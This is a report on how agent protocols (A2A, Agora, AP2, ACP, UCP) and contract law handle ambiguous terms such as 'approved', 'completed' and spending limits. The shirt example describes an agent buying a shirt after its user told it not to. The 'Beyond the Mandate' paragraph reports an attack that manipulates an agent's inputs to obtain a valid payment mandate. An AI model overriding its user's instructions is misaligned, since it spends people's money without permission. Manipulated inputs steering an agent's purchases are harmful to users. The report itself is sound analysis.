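An agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that gives the agent's name and skills and explains how to reach it and log in. Each skill has a name, a description and some keywords, and may have example requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", and Ghumare compares the examples to product copy. The fields for a skill's inputs and outputs list only media types, such as `application/json`. A firm can sign its card to prove who issued it, but the signature doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate.

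The client then sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. Each message has a role, "user" or "agent", which shows only whether it comes from the client or the server. A2A has no equivalent of FIPA's performatives to label the sender's purpose. "400 valves at 120 each" could be an order or an invitation to quote, and no standard A2A field distinguishes the two, as both FIPA and X12 did.

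If the work takes more than one reply, the server opens a task and reports its state. A task can be submitted or working, or it can pause because the agent requires input or authentication. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. A ninth state, "unspecified", is for tasks in an unknown condition. Any output, such as a document, is called an artifact.

Firms can add to A2A through extensions, which they list on the agent card and identify by a web address. An agent can mark an extension as required, and it must then return an error to any client that doesn't declare support for it. A client can declare support and still implement the extension wrongly.

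A2A has careful rules for changing its own vocabulary. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a client to state which version it uses, and the server must interpret the request by that version or return an error. When the maintainers rename a field, they keep the old name until at least the next major version. These rules guard against accidents like Knight Capital's with its reused flag. But they cover only A2A's own fields, so a buyer could change what it means by "approved" without the version number changing.

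### A purchase through A2A

Suppose a buyer's agent wants 400 valves at 120 each and has told the supplier's agent that its limit is 50,000.

| Step | What A2A settles | What it leaves to the firms |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's agent reads the supplier's card | Where the card is and which fields it has | Whether the skill "valve orders" covers binding orders or only quotations |
| It sends the quantity, price and limit | The sender's role and the form of the message | Whether this is an order, and what the limit covers |
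| The task is "submitted" | The supplier's agent has acknowledged the task | Whether either firm is bound |
| The task is "working" | The supplier's agent is processing it | Whether the supplier has reserved any valves |
| The task is "input required" | The task waits for an answer | When the supplier's agent ought to ask |
| The supplier's agent returns an artifact | The artifact's number and format | Whether the document is a quotation, a confirmation or an invoice |
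| The task is "completed" | The task has ended and accepts no more messages | Whether the supplier has booked, shipped or delivered the valves |

"Completed" probably carries the most risk. The specification defines it only as a task that has finished successfully, and success depends on the task. A supplier whose agent takes orders may mark the task completed when the order is in its system. If the buyer's software treats "completed" as proof of delivery, it will release 48,000 for valves that are still in the warehouse. A2A uses "completed" for the successful end of any task, whereas X12 has separate documents for receiving an order, accepting it and shipping the goods.

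Other task states commit the supplier to less than a buyer might expect. The supplier's agent can reject a task it has already started, so a buyer that turns away other suppliers when it sees "working" may end up without valves. The buyer can ask to cancel, but the supplier's agent may be unable to do so, and A2A doesn't specify who pays for work already done.

A clarification can also be lost. Suppose the supplier's agent asks, before it opens a task, whether the limit covers the whole year, and the buyer's agent confirms that it does. Under the specification, agents may exchange such messages before a task begins, but the task's history may omit them. The server decides which messages to keep, and clients must not rely on it to keep any unless the firms have agreed otherwise. The shared history might therefore lack the exchange that would settle a later dispute over the limit, so the buyer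 should keep its own copy. A context number can link later orders to the first, but the supplier's agent may let that context expire.

Under A2A, the buyer's agent could even place the same order twice. By default, it waits for a reply until the task ends or pauses, and Ghumare warns that the connection often times out during long tasks. If the buyer's agent then sends the order again, the supplier's agent may recognize the duplicate, but A2A doesn't require it to. Two orders would cost 96,000, well over the buyer's limit for the year, but each would pass the supplier's check on individual orders.

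### What the 2026 survey compared

Yuan and colleagues surveyed 18 protocols and rated each one's support for nine criteria as explicit, partial, or little to none. Three criteria cover delivery (transport, streaming and security), and three cover the form of messages (schemas, task or session management, and error handling). The three for meaning are clarification (whether an agent can ask what a request means), context (whether the agents maintain a shared understanding as they go) and verification (whether they can check that a result is what the sender intended).

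Thirteen of the protocols explicitly support transport, and 12 explicitly support schemas, but 10 have little or no support for clarification. The table shows how five well-known protocols scored on meaning.

| Protocol | Clarification | Context | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Agent Connect Protocol (Cisco) | Little or none | Explicit | Partial |
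| Agent Network Protocol | Little or none | Explicit | Explicit |
| A2A | Explicit | Explicit | Partial |
| Agora | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

Yuan and colleagues based the scores mainly on official specifications and stated design goals, and they caution against reading the comparison as a ranking. They did not test whether agents using Agora misunderstood each other less than agents using MCP. The overall counts also depend on which protocols they included. One of these, CrowdES, got the lowest score on all nine criteria, which suggests that it is hardly a communication protocol.

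A2A's scores look generous. Yuan and colleagues credit agent cards with clearly defining inputs and outputs, but version 1.0 requires only their media types. The survey also contradicts itself on clarification, first listing A2A among the protocols with no built-in way to ask which Springfield a customer means, then using the same example to show how A2A resolves an ambiguity. A2A's "input required" state does let an agent stop and ask, so it is better equipped than MCP, but the agent must still notice that it should ask.

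### Adding a layer for meaning

Network engineers traditionally divide communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications at the top. Fleming and colleagues at Cisco propose two more for agents. Layer 8 would standardize the form of messages and bring back performatives such as REQUEST, PROPOSE and ACCEPT. In Layer 9, agents would agree on meaning before starting work. They would find or negotiate a "Shared Context", a schema of the concepts, tasks and details the job involves, and then lock it. Software would check each message against the schema before passing it to the language model.

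Their example is the request "Book a ticket to New York", which leaves out the date, the airport, the class and the passenger. An agent can guess, refuse or ask, and each question requires another run of a language model. A Shared Context for travel would list the required details in advance, so the check would catch an incomplete request immediately.

This should work well for missing information, but not for differences nobody foresaw. If the Shared Context described "limit" only as "maximum spending", both agents could lock it and 50,000 would pass every check. The layer is also only a proposal, and Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that no existing protocol provides a layer 9.

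*Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers more detailed rules. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one has no official standing. It would add a "semantic envelope" to a message, for example in A2A's metadata. The envelope identifies the sender's ontology and its version, the skill the sender wants and the goal of the task. It can also define individual terms, as in one example where it specifies that "LLM" means a large language model and not a Master of Laws degree.

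The receiver must then classify the messages as compatible, incompatible, or indeterminate. They are compatible if the receiver has confirmed every required term and condition, either directly or through a mapping it accepts. They are incompatible if it has found a conflict. They are indeterminate if it can't tell, perhaps because a definition is unavailable or two different mappings could apply. The receiver may rely on the terms only if the messages are compatible, and it must not fill gaps by guessing or matching labels that look alike.

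The supplier's agent would have had to stop at "limit", because the buyer's message would have pointed to a definition, such as "total for the calendar year, including tax", for which the supplier had no accepted mapping. The result would have been indeterminate, and someone would have had to resolve it before the first shipment. The draft also forbids agents from assuming that a mapping works in reverse, so a valid mapping from "vendor" to "supplier" would not let agents treat resellers as vendors.

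The rules became much stricter during 2026. In an earlier version, posted in April under the same title, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an example in which software matched "radiology-report-summary" to "clinical-note-summarize" with a confidence of 0.91, which was enough for one agent to discover the other. If several mappings were possible, agents were to follow local policy first and then prefer the mapping with the highest confidence. In the October version, a score of 0.91 only makes a mapping a candidate. Someone must still validate its direction, versions and conditions, and one agent's choice of mapping doesn't count as the other's agreement. The October rule is safer because ontology matchers often assign high confidence to wrong mappings.

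The draft's approach also takes more work because it doesn't supply definitions for any industry, so firms would have to write their own and have people or trusted organizations approve the mappings. A supplier with 500 small customers might face hundreds of indeterminate results and be tempted to accept mappings without much scrutiny. The envelope could also be wrong if it points to a definition that the sender's order system doesn't follow. Zhang and colleagues describe how their examples should turn out but report no tests.

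### Negotiating a protocol at run time

Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not require agents to share definitions in advance. Two agents begin in ordinary language, propose meanings for the terms and units they need, and record what they agree on in a "protocol document". A hash, a short code computed from the text, identifies the document and changes whenever the wording does. If the agents often exchange the same kind of message, each uses its language model once to write a program that follows the document. Later messages include the hash and go straight to the program. If a message fails a check, the agents can return to ordinary language and revise the document.

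The buyer and supplier's document might define the limit as the total of all invoices in a calendar year, including tax. The negotiation gives them a chance to discuss the term, which A2A doesn't require them to do, and other firms can later adopt the document instead of starting from scratch.

But the hash proves only that both agents have the same text. Their programs may still interpret it differently. If a supplier ships in December and invoices in January, one program might count the sale in the old year and the other in the new one. Both would cite the same hash, and neither would report an error.

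Yuan and colleagues report that agents in demonstrations needed their language models less as they reused documents, and that costs fell substantially. They see this as a sign that shared meanings persist across a network of agents. The savings are weak evidence for that, because the programs in the approved-vendor example also ran cheaply and without errors three times in a row.

The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project that Gaowei Chang started in 2024, also lets agents negotiate in ordinary language how they will communicate, then generate the code to do it. Its design lets them agree on test cases and try out the code together before using it. The agents would discover this way that their programs put the December shipment in different years, but only if they thought to test that case (see the later section on testing shared terms).

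### Should a base protocol define meaning at all?

Many engineers would say that A2A is right to leave meaning out. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Saltzer, Reed and Clark, is the classic statement of the principle that a network should leave a function to the programs at its ends if only those programs can carry it out completely and correctly. Only the buyer's systems determine what "approved" permits, so a definition in A2A would be either too vague to help or wrong for many firms. More than 150 organizations, some of them competitors, would also have to agree on it. FIPA tried to build meaning into its standard, and few firms used it. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, spread widely without defining what pages contain.

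Fleming and colleagues read HTTP's history as a warning. HTTP began as a simple way to fetch documents, and developers had to add cookies, caching and much else to meet needs its designers had not covered. The researchers predict that if agent protocols don't define what messages mean, firms will end up with "a thousand different ways" to book a flight, all hidden inside messages that look standard. The risk they describe is plausible, and private EDI conventions are a precedent. But HTTP is a poor example of the harm, because the patched version became one of the most widely used protocols in the world.

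There is a strong case for leaving definitions out of a message standard, but a much weaker one for leaving out procedures. A2A could require servers to keep every clarification, or provide a standard field that points to the definition a sender is using, without itself defining terms such as "vendor". A field that marks a message as an order or a request for a quotation would also be easy to add. FIPA made that distinction in the 1990s, and firms could use it without adopting FIPA's logic of beliefs.

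Firms can already add all of this through extensions, but an extension works only if both sides adopt it. The IETF draft warns that a card listing an optional extension doesn't prove that the counterparty has accepted it, and ebXML's registries of business terms failed for lack of adoption. Firms are more likely to agree on a few terms in an area such as payment, where a misunderstanding immediately costs one of them money. Google and PayPal are already extending A2A with a protocol for recording what a buyer has authorized.

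## Payment protocols and what a user has approved

When people shop online, one click on "buy" shows that they have chosen the item, accepted the price and agreed to pay. When an agent shops for someone, these become separate steps, and several companies may each record a step as an "approval". Payment protocols for agents set out who must approve what, and how a merchant or bank can check that approval.

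### Five things "approved" can mean

Suppose a user asks an agent to find running shoes. By the time the shoes arrive, "approved" could have meant any of the following.

| Meaning | Who decides | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the shoes | The user | The user may want only a recommendation |
| The user permits this agent to buy them | The user | The bank may refuse the charge |
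| The bank authorizes the charge | The bank that issued the card | The merchant may have sold out |
| The merchant accepts the order | The merchant | The money may not have arrived |
| The money is settled | The banks and the card network | The user may return the shoes |

AI Engineer's *Agentic commerce* makes similar distinctions, and adds that checkout software must distinguish what the merchant accepted from what happened to the payment. Confusing these meanings can cost the user or the merchant money. An agent that takes "I like those" as permission will buy shoes the user was only considering. A merchant whose software treats the bank's authorization as payment may ship the shoes and never receive the money, because an authorization only reserves the money and can expire.

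### How AP2 records an approval

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an extension of A2A and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

AP2 records approvals in mandates, which are signed digital statements of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. These companies are the merchant's payment processor, the card network and a "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, that supplies the card details.

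Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed one authorizes a particular purchase.

In AP2, if the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs a checkout, which records the items, price and terms. The agent drafts two closed mandates, and the user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not rely on a language model. AP2 has this rule because its designers treat every model as a potential attacker.

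If the user wants to leave, the agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The user then approves open mandates, which name the agent's cryptographic key so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates itself.

| Document | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | The merchant |
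| Open mandates | Nobody, as the purchase doesn't need them | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf |
| Closed mandates | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | The agent |

The merchant can verify that the signatures are valid and that the agent is buying exactly what the merchant offered. If the user was away, the merchant also checks the items and its own name against the open Checkout Mandate. The credential provider and the network check the payee, amount, currency and dates against the Payment Mandate.

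Neither side checks the whole request. The Checkout Mandate has no field for the user's spending limit, and the Payment Mandate doesn't list the goods. Both mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's checkout, so an investigator can match the two mandates later.

The merchant and its payment processor each return a signed receipt. A payment receipt has the status "Success" or "Error", but AP2 doesn't specify whether "Success" means the bank has authorized the charge or the money has moved. With a card, those two events can be days apart.

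### "Running shoes under 100, returnable"

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy "running shoes under 100, returnable" and then leaves. The agent has to turn these words into open mandates.

| Condition | Field in the mandates | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | A list of acceptable products | The merchant |
| Under 100 | A maximum payment and a currency | The credential provider and the card network |
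| Returnable | None | Nobody, unless the agent reads the return policy |

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two conditions for a purchase, a list of permitted merchants and a list of items with their quantities. If a user asks for running shoes, the agent has to decide which products qualify before the user leaves. If it lists three trail shoes and the user runs on roads, the merchant will accept the order because the shoes are on the list. The list includes each product's title, so an attentive user could spot the error on the approval screen. If a suitable pair that isn't on the list goes on sale the next day, the agent can't buy it without asking the user again.

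The price limit looks simpler because it is a number. Suppose the shoes cost $94, shipping is $6 and sales tax is 8% of the shoes' price.

| What the user counts | Amount | Under 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes | $94.00 | Yes |
| Shoes and shipping | $100.00 | Only if "under" includes exactly 100 |
| Shoes and tax | $101.52 | No |
| Shoes, shipping and tax | $107.52 | No |

AP2's *Payment Mandate* settles this by comparing the limit with the final payment. With a limit of $100, the credential provider would reject the $107.52 payment, even though a user who meant the price tag would have happily paid it. AP2 would accept a payment of exactly $100, so an agent that takes "under" literally has to set the limit at $99.99.

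The agent could raise the maximum to $108 to leave room for tax and shipping. But AP2 has no separate limit for the price of an item, so if the shoes then went up to $105 with free shipping and no tax, the payment would still pass even though their price would be over $100.

The agent also has to choose a currency for the limit. A user in Toronto who says "100" probably means Canadian dollars, but one planning a trip to New York may not. The merchant chooses the checkout currency under the Universal Commerce Protocol, which is often used with AP2. AP2 requires the payment to be in the same currency as the limit, so a limit in US dollars blocks a €60 pair of shoes. If the agent sets the limit at €100 instead, a €95 pair passes. At $1.15 to the euro, the user's bank would charge $109.25 before any fees.

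Developers can misread even the unit of the limit. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $100 is 10000. A complete sample purchase in the documentation follows this rule, but the short example beside the definition has `"max": 100.50`. If an agent's developer copied that style and wrote 100 for $100, a credential provider that followed the definition would enforce a limit of one dollar. The user would soon notice that every purchase failed.

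The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the agent correctly writes 10000, but the credential provider's developers followed the short example. Their software would read a limit of $10,000 and allow almost any purchase. Nobody would see an error, and tests with legitimate purchases would all succeed.

AP2 has no field for "returnable". Its sample checkout contains the text "30-day returns", and the merchant's signature proves that the merchant offered those terms. But the text doesn't specify whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery, whether the customer gets money or store credit, or who pays the postage. A user who is present can read the policy and decide whether it is good enough, but if the user is away, the agent has to use its language model to decide.

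Developers can add their own conditions to AP2 if they give each one a unique name, a schema and a method for checking it. For example, a "returnable" condition could require a full refund for at least 30 days after delivery. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant or payment company that doesn't recognize a condition must treat it as failed, and can use the resulting error to bring the user back. A merchant can also ask the user to return if it isn't sure it can meet the request.

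This is a good rule because it exposes failures that might otherwise go unnoticed. However, every unusual condition may lose the merchant a sale and take up the user's time, which gives agent providers a reason to leave such conditions out.

An earlier version of AP2 kept the user's request in ordinary language. Documentation on Docs.rs for a third-party implementation shows a required description of what the user wants, which the user had to confirm. No program could reliably check "returnable" in that description, but the word was in the signed record. The current mandates define no equivalent field, so the word may now appear only in the agent provider's log of the conversation.

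### Other commerce protocols and the card networks

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, mainly defines the checkout. Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints* covers how an agent creates, updates and completes a checkout, with fields for the buyer, the items and shipping. In Stripe's *AI shopping assistants*, the user approves the final payment, much as in AP2 when the user is present. Stripe's sample request is for an air filter, "same brand if possible, under $40, delivered by Thursday". A program can check the delivery date and the price, but "if possible" leaves the agent to decide how hard to look for the same brand.

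According to *Agentic checkout*, a developer's project page, ACP payments can use Stripe's Shared Payment Token, which works only for one merchant, up to a set amount and until it expires. These limits resemble the ones in a Payment Mandate but don't identify the goods.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) defines more of the merchant's terms. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* describes a checkout that lists the subtotal, tax and total separately and has an optional field for return and refund policies. The checkout's status values also separate some of the meanings of "approved". A checkout can be "ready for complete" before the user has agreed to anything. UCP relies on AP2 mandates to prove the user's consent, and once both sides have chosen to use them, neither may go back to an ordinary checkout.

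UCP's maintainers also found a contradiction in the AP2 specification. One page restricts merchants to certain methods of signing a checkout, while another allows any method if the checkout contains enough random data. If two firms followed different pages, one would reject the other's signatures. This failure would be inconvenient but easy to notice, unlike a misread spending limit.

The card networks focus on who the agent is and whether the cardholder authorized it. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the networks' schemes for verifying agents and recording cardholders' intent to affect what evidence retailers need in disputes. American Express has also promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by "agent error" when they use specified agents, CBS News reported. It will still have to decide what counts as an error. If a user asks for shoes "under 100" and the card is charged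 $107.52, the agent may have made a mistake or may have taken "100" as a limit on the listed price.

| Scheme | Terms it mainly defines | How the user's approval enters |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Permitted items, merchants, amounts and dates | Signed mandates |
| ACP | Buyer, items, shipping and the steps of a checkout | The user approves the final payment |
| UCP | Price breakdown, currency, policies and checkout status | AP2 mandates, if both sides use them |
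| Card networks' schemes | The agent's identity and authority | A record of the cardholder's intent |

Merchants will probably have to support several payment protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their agent protocols interoperable (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). The companies will need to match the meanings of their fields as well as the formats. If one protocol limits each payment and another limits monthly spending, software that copies the number from one to the other will change what the user approved.

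### The shirt that the agent should not have bought

In an August 2026 article, Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gave a simple example of a dispute. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. Stuff republished the article as *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026).

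When the user disputes the charge, the retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user gave the agent.

The original error was the agent disobeying its own user, which isn't a meaning mismatch between firms. But the firms also had different operational meanings of "authorized". The user may have connected the agent to the retailer weeks earlier, which gave it an access token, a digital pass to the account. The retailer took "authorized" to mean that the token was valid, while the user took it to mean permission for this purchase. The user's instruction would have exposed the difference, but it never left the agent provider's system.

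Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can check, such as "no purchase". The user would approve these limits and the provider would sign them. A reference number for the task would appear in all three companies' records. The retailer would check the limits before accepting an order. The provider would also keep the user's original words so that an investigator could see whether the provider had translated them correctly.

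AP2 already does part of this. A retailer that insisted on mandates would probably have refused the shirt order, because the user had never approved a mandate for it. An agent without a mandate can't complete a purchase, so AP2 doesn't need a "do not buy" field. But the agent could have used an unexpired mandate from the user's earlier search for shirts under $30, if that mandate listed this shirt. AP2 recommends making open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which reduces this risk.

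### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require some of these records. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The bill covers "custodial user agents", which act for a user with documented, limited and revocable authority.

Much of the bill is about competition. The June draft would require online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers to open an interface to outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. Amazon would presumably have to admit some of the agents it now blocks. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office, adds that agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty and face strict limits on how they use personal data. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy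 AI agents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of vetted agent providers.

The bill would also generally require agents to record their actions in real time. It directs NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent, and for keeping records that others can audit. But Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require companies to link their records from the user's instruction to the final purchase. The retailer, provider and payment service in the shirt example could all comply and still be unable to settle the dispute. NIST's planned work on agents' identity and permissions would start with agents inside organizations and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later.

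The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raises the problem of vague instructions. A user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" may get a much more expensive room than expected. Even a perfect record of the delegation wouldn't establish how much the agent was allowed to spend on a "good" hotel. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't allocate losses when a verified agent acts without authorization.

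The bill is not law. The official record lists the version introduced in the Senate (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, Warner or another senator could reintroduce it.

### How much typed limits and an audit trail help

AP2's designers would reply that they never meant to rely on an agent's understanding of ordinary language. They want proof of intent from the user, limits that software can check, and a signed record of every transaction. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, makes a similar case in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He argues that every agent should have a verifiable identity, a defined scope, and a link to a person who can withdraw its authority.

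AP2's typed limits would have prevented the most expensive part of the approved-vendor mismatch. AP2 has separate fields for the maximum of a single payment and the total of repeated payments, which it calls a budget. The manufacturer would have had to choose between them when it set the limit of 50,000. Either would have blocked the first payment of 57,600, because AP2 compares both limits with the final amount, including tax. Choosing a field would also make clear whether Walmart's $100 limit applies to each order or to a longer period.

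The designers also argue that spending limits cap the damage even when the agent chooses badly, which is true of financial losses. If a $100 limit on a single purchase is correctly enforced, a user who gets the wrong shoes can lose at most $100, and the merchant may find it cheaper to give a refund than to argue. A limit is less reassuring for a company that gives its purchasing agent a budget of $5 million.

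Typed fields can also be ambiguous. A mandate can allow "monthly" payments, which AP2 defines only as payments "sufficiently separated in time". If the agent pays on 31 January, one credential provider might allow the next payment on 28 February, while another might require a 30-day wait. The budget definition doesn't specify whether the amount is in dollars or cents. Adding a sentence to AP2 for each problem could fix both, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition of "returnable".

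The weakest point is the step before the signature, when the agent turns the user's words into fields. AP2 leaves the method to the agent's developer and relies on the user to catch mistakes on the approval screen. In one AP2 example, the approval request has separate parts for the screen and the mandate. The user sees a total of 150.00, and the payment companies check an amount of 15000, which is the same total in hundredths. But if a screen showed only "Limit: $100", the user would have to guess whether that included tax and shipping. The signature would prove that the user accepted those words, but not how the user understood them.

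AP2 lets an agent's provider sign instead of the user after the provider's own software has obtained the user's consent, and merchants then trust the provider. This makes AP2 easier to adopt, because users don't need a digital credential from a bank. But if the user later denies having consented, the main evidence comes from the company whose agent is in dispute.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. They showed that an attacker who manipulates what an agent sees before the signature can get a valid mandate for a purchase the user didn't intend. An honest misunderstanding before the signature would produce an equally valid mandate.

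AP2 should still make many disputes easier to resolve. In the shirt example, the companies have no shared record of what the user allowed. With mandates, they could start from the same signed record of items, amounts and dates, and argue only about what it left out. AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reported in June that companies were negotiating liability with one another individually, with no standard for purchases a user did not intend.

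## Contract law when two parties meant different things

Firms that have not agreed who pays for a misunderstanding must rely on general contract law. When parties dispute what their words meant, courts usually start from what they wrote, said and did, because nobody can inspect what a person privately meant.

In *Embry v. Hargadine*, a 1907 Missouri case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formation*, an employee whose yearly contract had run out told the company's president that he would quit at once unless he got another year. By the employee's account, the president answered "Go ahead, you're all right" and told him not to worry. The appeal court held that if the conversation went that way and the employee took the answer as a yes, the company had renewed the contract. The president's intent didn't matter, because any reasonable person would have understood the answer the same way.

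A purchasing agent's "approved" could bind its firm in the same way. But the test doesn't settle the meaning when a reasonable person could take the words in either of two senses.

### Two ships named Peerless

The classic case of a contract with two equally good readings is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, which the Court of Exchequer decided in 1864. A seller agreed to supply 125 bales of Indian cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay", but two ships named Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship and sued when the buyers refused it. The buyers answered that they had meant the October ship.

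The seller's lawyer argued that the name of the ship hardly mattered, because the contract included it only to end the deal if the ship sank. One of the judges, Pollock, compared the contract to an order for wine from a particular estate when two estates have the same name. The buyers' lawyer then argued that the parties had never agreed on the same thing, so they had no contract. The judges stopped him there and ruled for the buyers.

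The judges decided only that the buyers' account, if true, was a good defense. They did not establish what either side had really meant. They also gave no reasons, so the principle that people usually cite the case for comes from the lawyer's argument.

Later courts nevertheless built a rule on it. One example is *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc.*, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints. A salesman quoted "fifty-six twenty" for a surge protector, meaning $5,620, but the customer's employee understood $56.20. The Idaho appeal court found no contract. Confusing dollars with cents in an AP2 spending limit would be the same hundredfold error.

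### What "chicken" means

The two readings of a disputed word are usually less evenly balanced than they were for "Peerless", and a court can look for evidence that favors one. In 1957 a New York company sold frozen chicken to a Swiss buyer under two contracts. The buyer expected young birds for broiling and frying, but the larger ones, at 2½ to 3 pounds, were older stewing chickens. The buyer sued, and in *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (1960) Judge Henry Friendly had to decide what "chicken" meant.

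The contract itself didn't settle the question. The buyer pointed out that the smaller birds in the order had to be young, because older ones don't come in that size, and argued that the larger birds must be young too. Judge Friendly replied that a seller could fill an order for apples in two sizes with two kinds of apple.

The negotiations helped the seller. The parties' cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". The buyer claimed it chose the English word because the German "Huhn" includes stewing chickens. But the seller's officer testified that he had asked the buyer's contact in New York which kind of chicken the buyer wanted, and that the contact said any kind and confirmed that the cable meant "Huhn". The buyer objected that the contact had no authority to interpret its cable. Friendly held that the buyer could not rely on the cable while disowning the explanation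 given by the person it had entrusted with it.

The buyer also tried to prove that the poultry trade used "chicken" only for young birds. The seller was new to the trade, so the buyer had to show either that the seller actually knew of this usage or that practically everyone did. The evidence was mixed. One of the buyer's own witnesses wrote "broiler" in his contracts when he wanted a broiler. A witness for the seller testified that everything is a chicken except a goose, a duck and a turkey.

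The contract called for "Grade A, Government Inspected" birds, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken. Judge Friendly saw some merit in the argument that the contract had adopted the regulations' definitions. An agent that cites an industry standard in a message could also adopt the standard's definitions, even if it only meant to specify a format.

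Prices supported the same conclusion. Young birds of the larger size cost 35 to 37 cents a pound, but the contract price was 33 cents. A seller supplying young birds would have lost $2,500 to $5,000 on the 125,000 pounds of larger birds in the two contracts, which the buyer could hardly have expected.

The parties' conduct after the first delivery made little difference. The seller stressed that the buyer had let the second shipment go ahead, but the buyer had protested immediately and kept protesting.

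Friendly concluded that the seller had honestly believed stewing chickens would do, and that this belief matched one objective meaning of "chicken." As the party suing, the buyer had to prove the narrower meaning, and it had not. In a 1961 dissent in another case, Friendly suggested that he might better have treated the dispute like the one over the Peerless and still left the loss with the buyer, because the seller had understandably acted on the deal.

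### What each side knew or had reason to know

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of US contract law that judges often follow, although it isn't legislation. Section 20 covers when a misunderstanding prevents a contract from forming, and section 201 (in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*) covers whose meaning a term has. Under both, the outcome depends on what each party knew about the other's meaning. If the parties meant the same thing, that meaning applies, even if outsiders would read the words differently. The table shows what happens if they meant materially different things.

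| When they made the agreement | Whose meaning counts |
|---|---|
| Neither party knew or had reason to know the other's meaning | Neither's |
| The supplier knew the buyer's meaning, and the buyer didn't know the supplier's | The buyer's |
| The supplier had reason to know the buyer's meaning, and the buyer had no reason to know the supplier's | The buyer's |
| Both knew, or both had reason to know | Neither's |

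The second and third rows also apply with the parties reversed. If neither meaning counts, the parties may have no contract. A party has "reason to know" something if a person of ordinary intelligence would infer it from the information the party has. Under the second row, a party that knew of the difference loses even if the other carelessly missed it.

The Restatement's examples show that numbers need interpretation as well. In one, a man guarantees his shopkeeper nephew's debts to a china supplier "to the amount of $200". The nephew buys $2,000 of china over the year, pays for half of it, and then defaults. The guarantee continues through the year rather than ending after the first $200 of purchases, because its purpose was to keep the shop in stock. In another example, a contract for horsemeat scraps requires at least 50% protein, but both parties know that their trade treats 49.5% as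 50%, so 49.5% is enough. An automated check that rejected the scraps at 49.5% would enforce a term the parties never agreed to.

When evidence of a contract's meaning conflicts, its express words generally carry the most weight, followed by how the parties carried it out, then how they handled earlier contracts, and then the custom of the trade. One party's conduct carries great weight only if the other party knew about it, had repeated chances to object and let it continue.

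### Two trading programs and a price 250 times too high

The leading case on contracts made by two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of the software, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

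On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its trading program, which made about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. By 19 April few orders were left, and Quoine's system calculated from them that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

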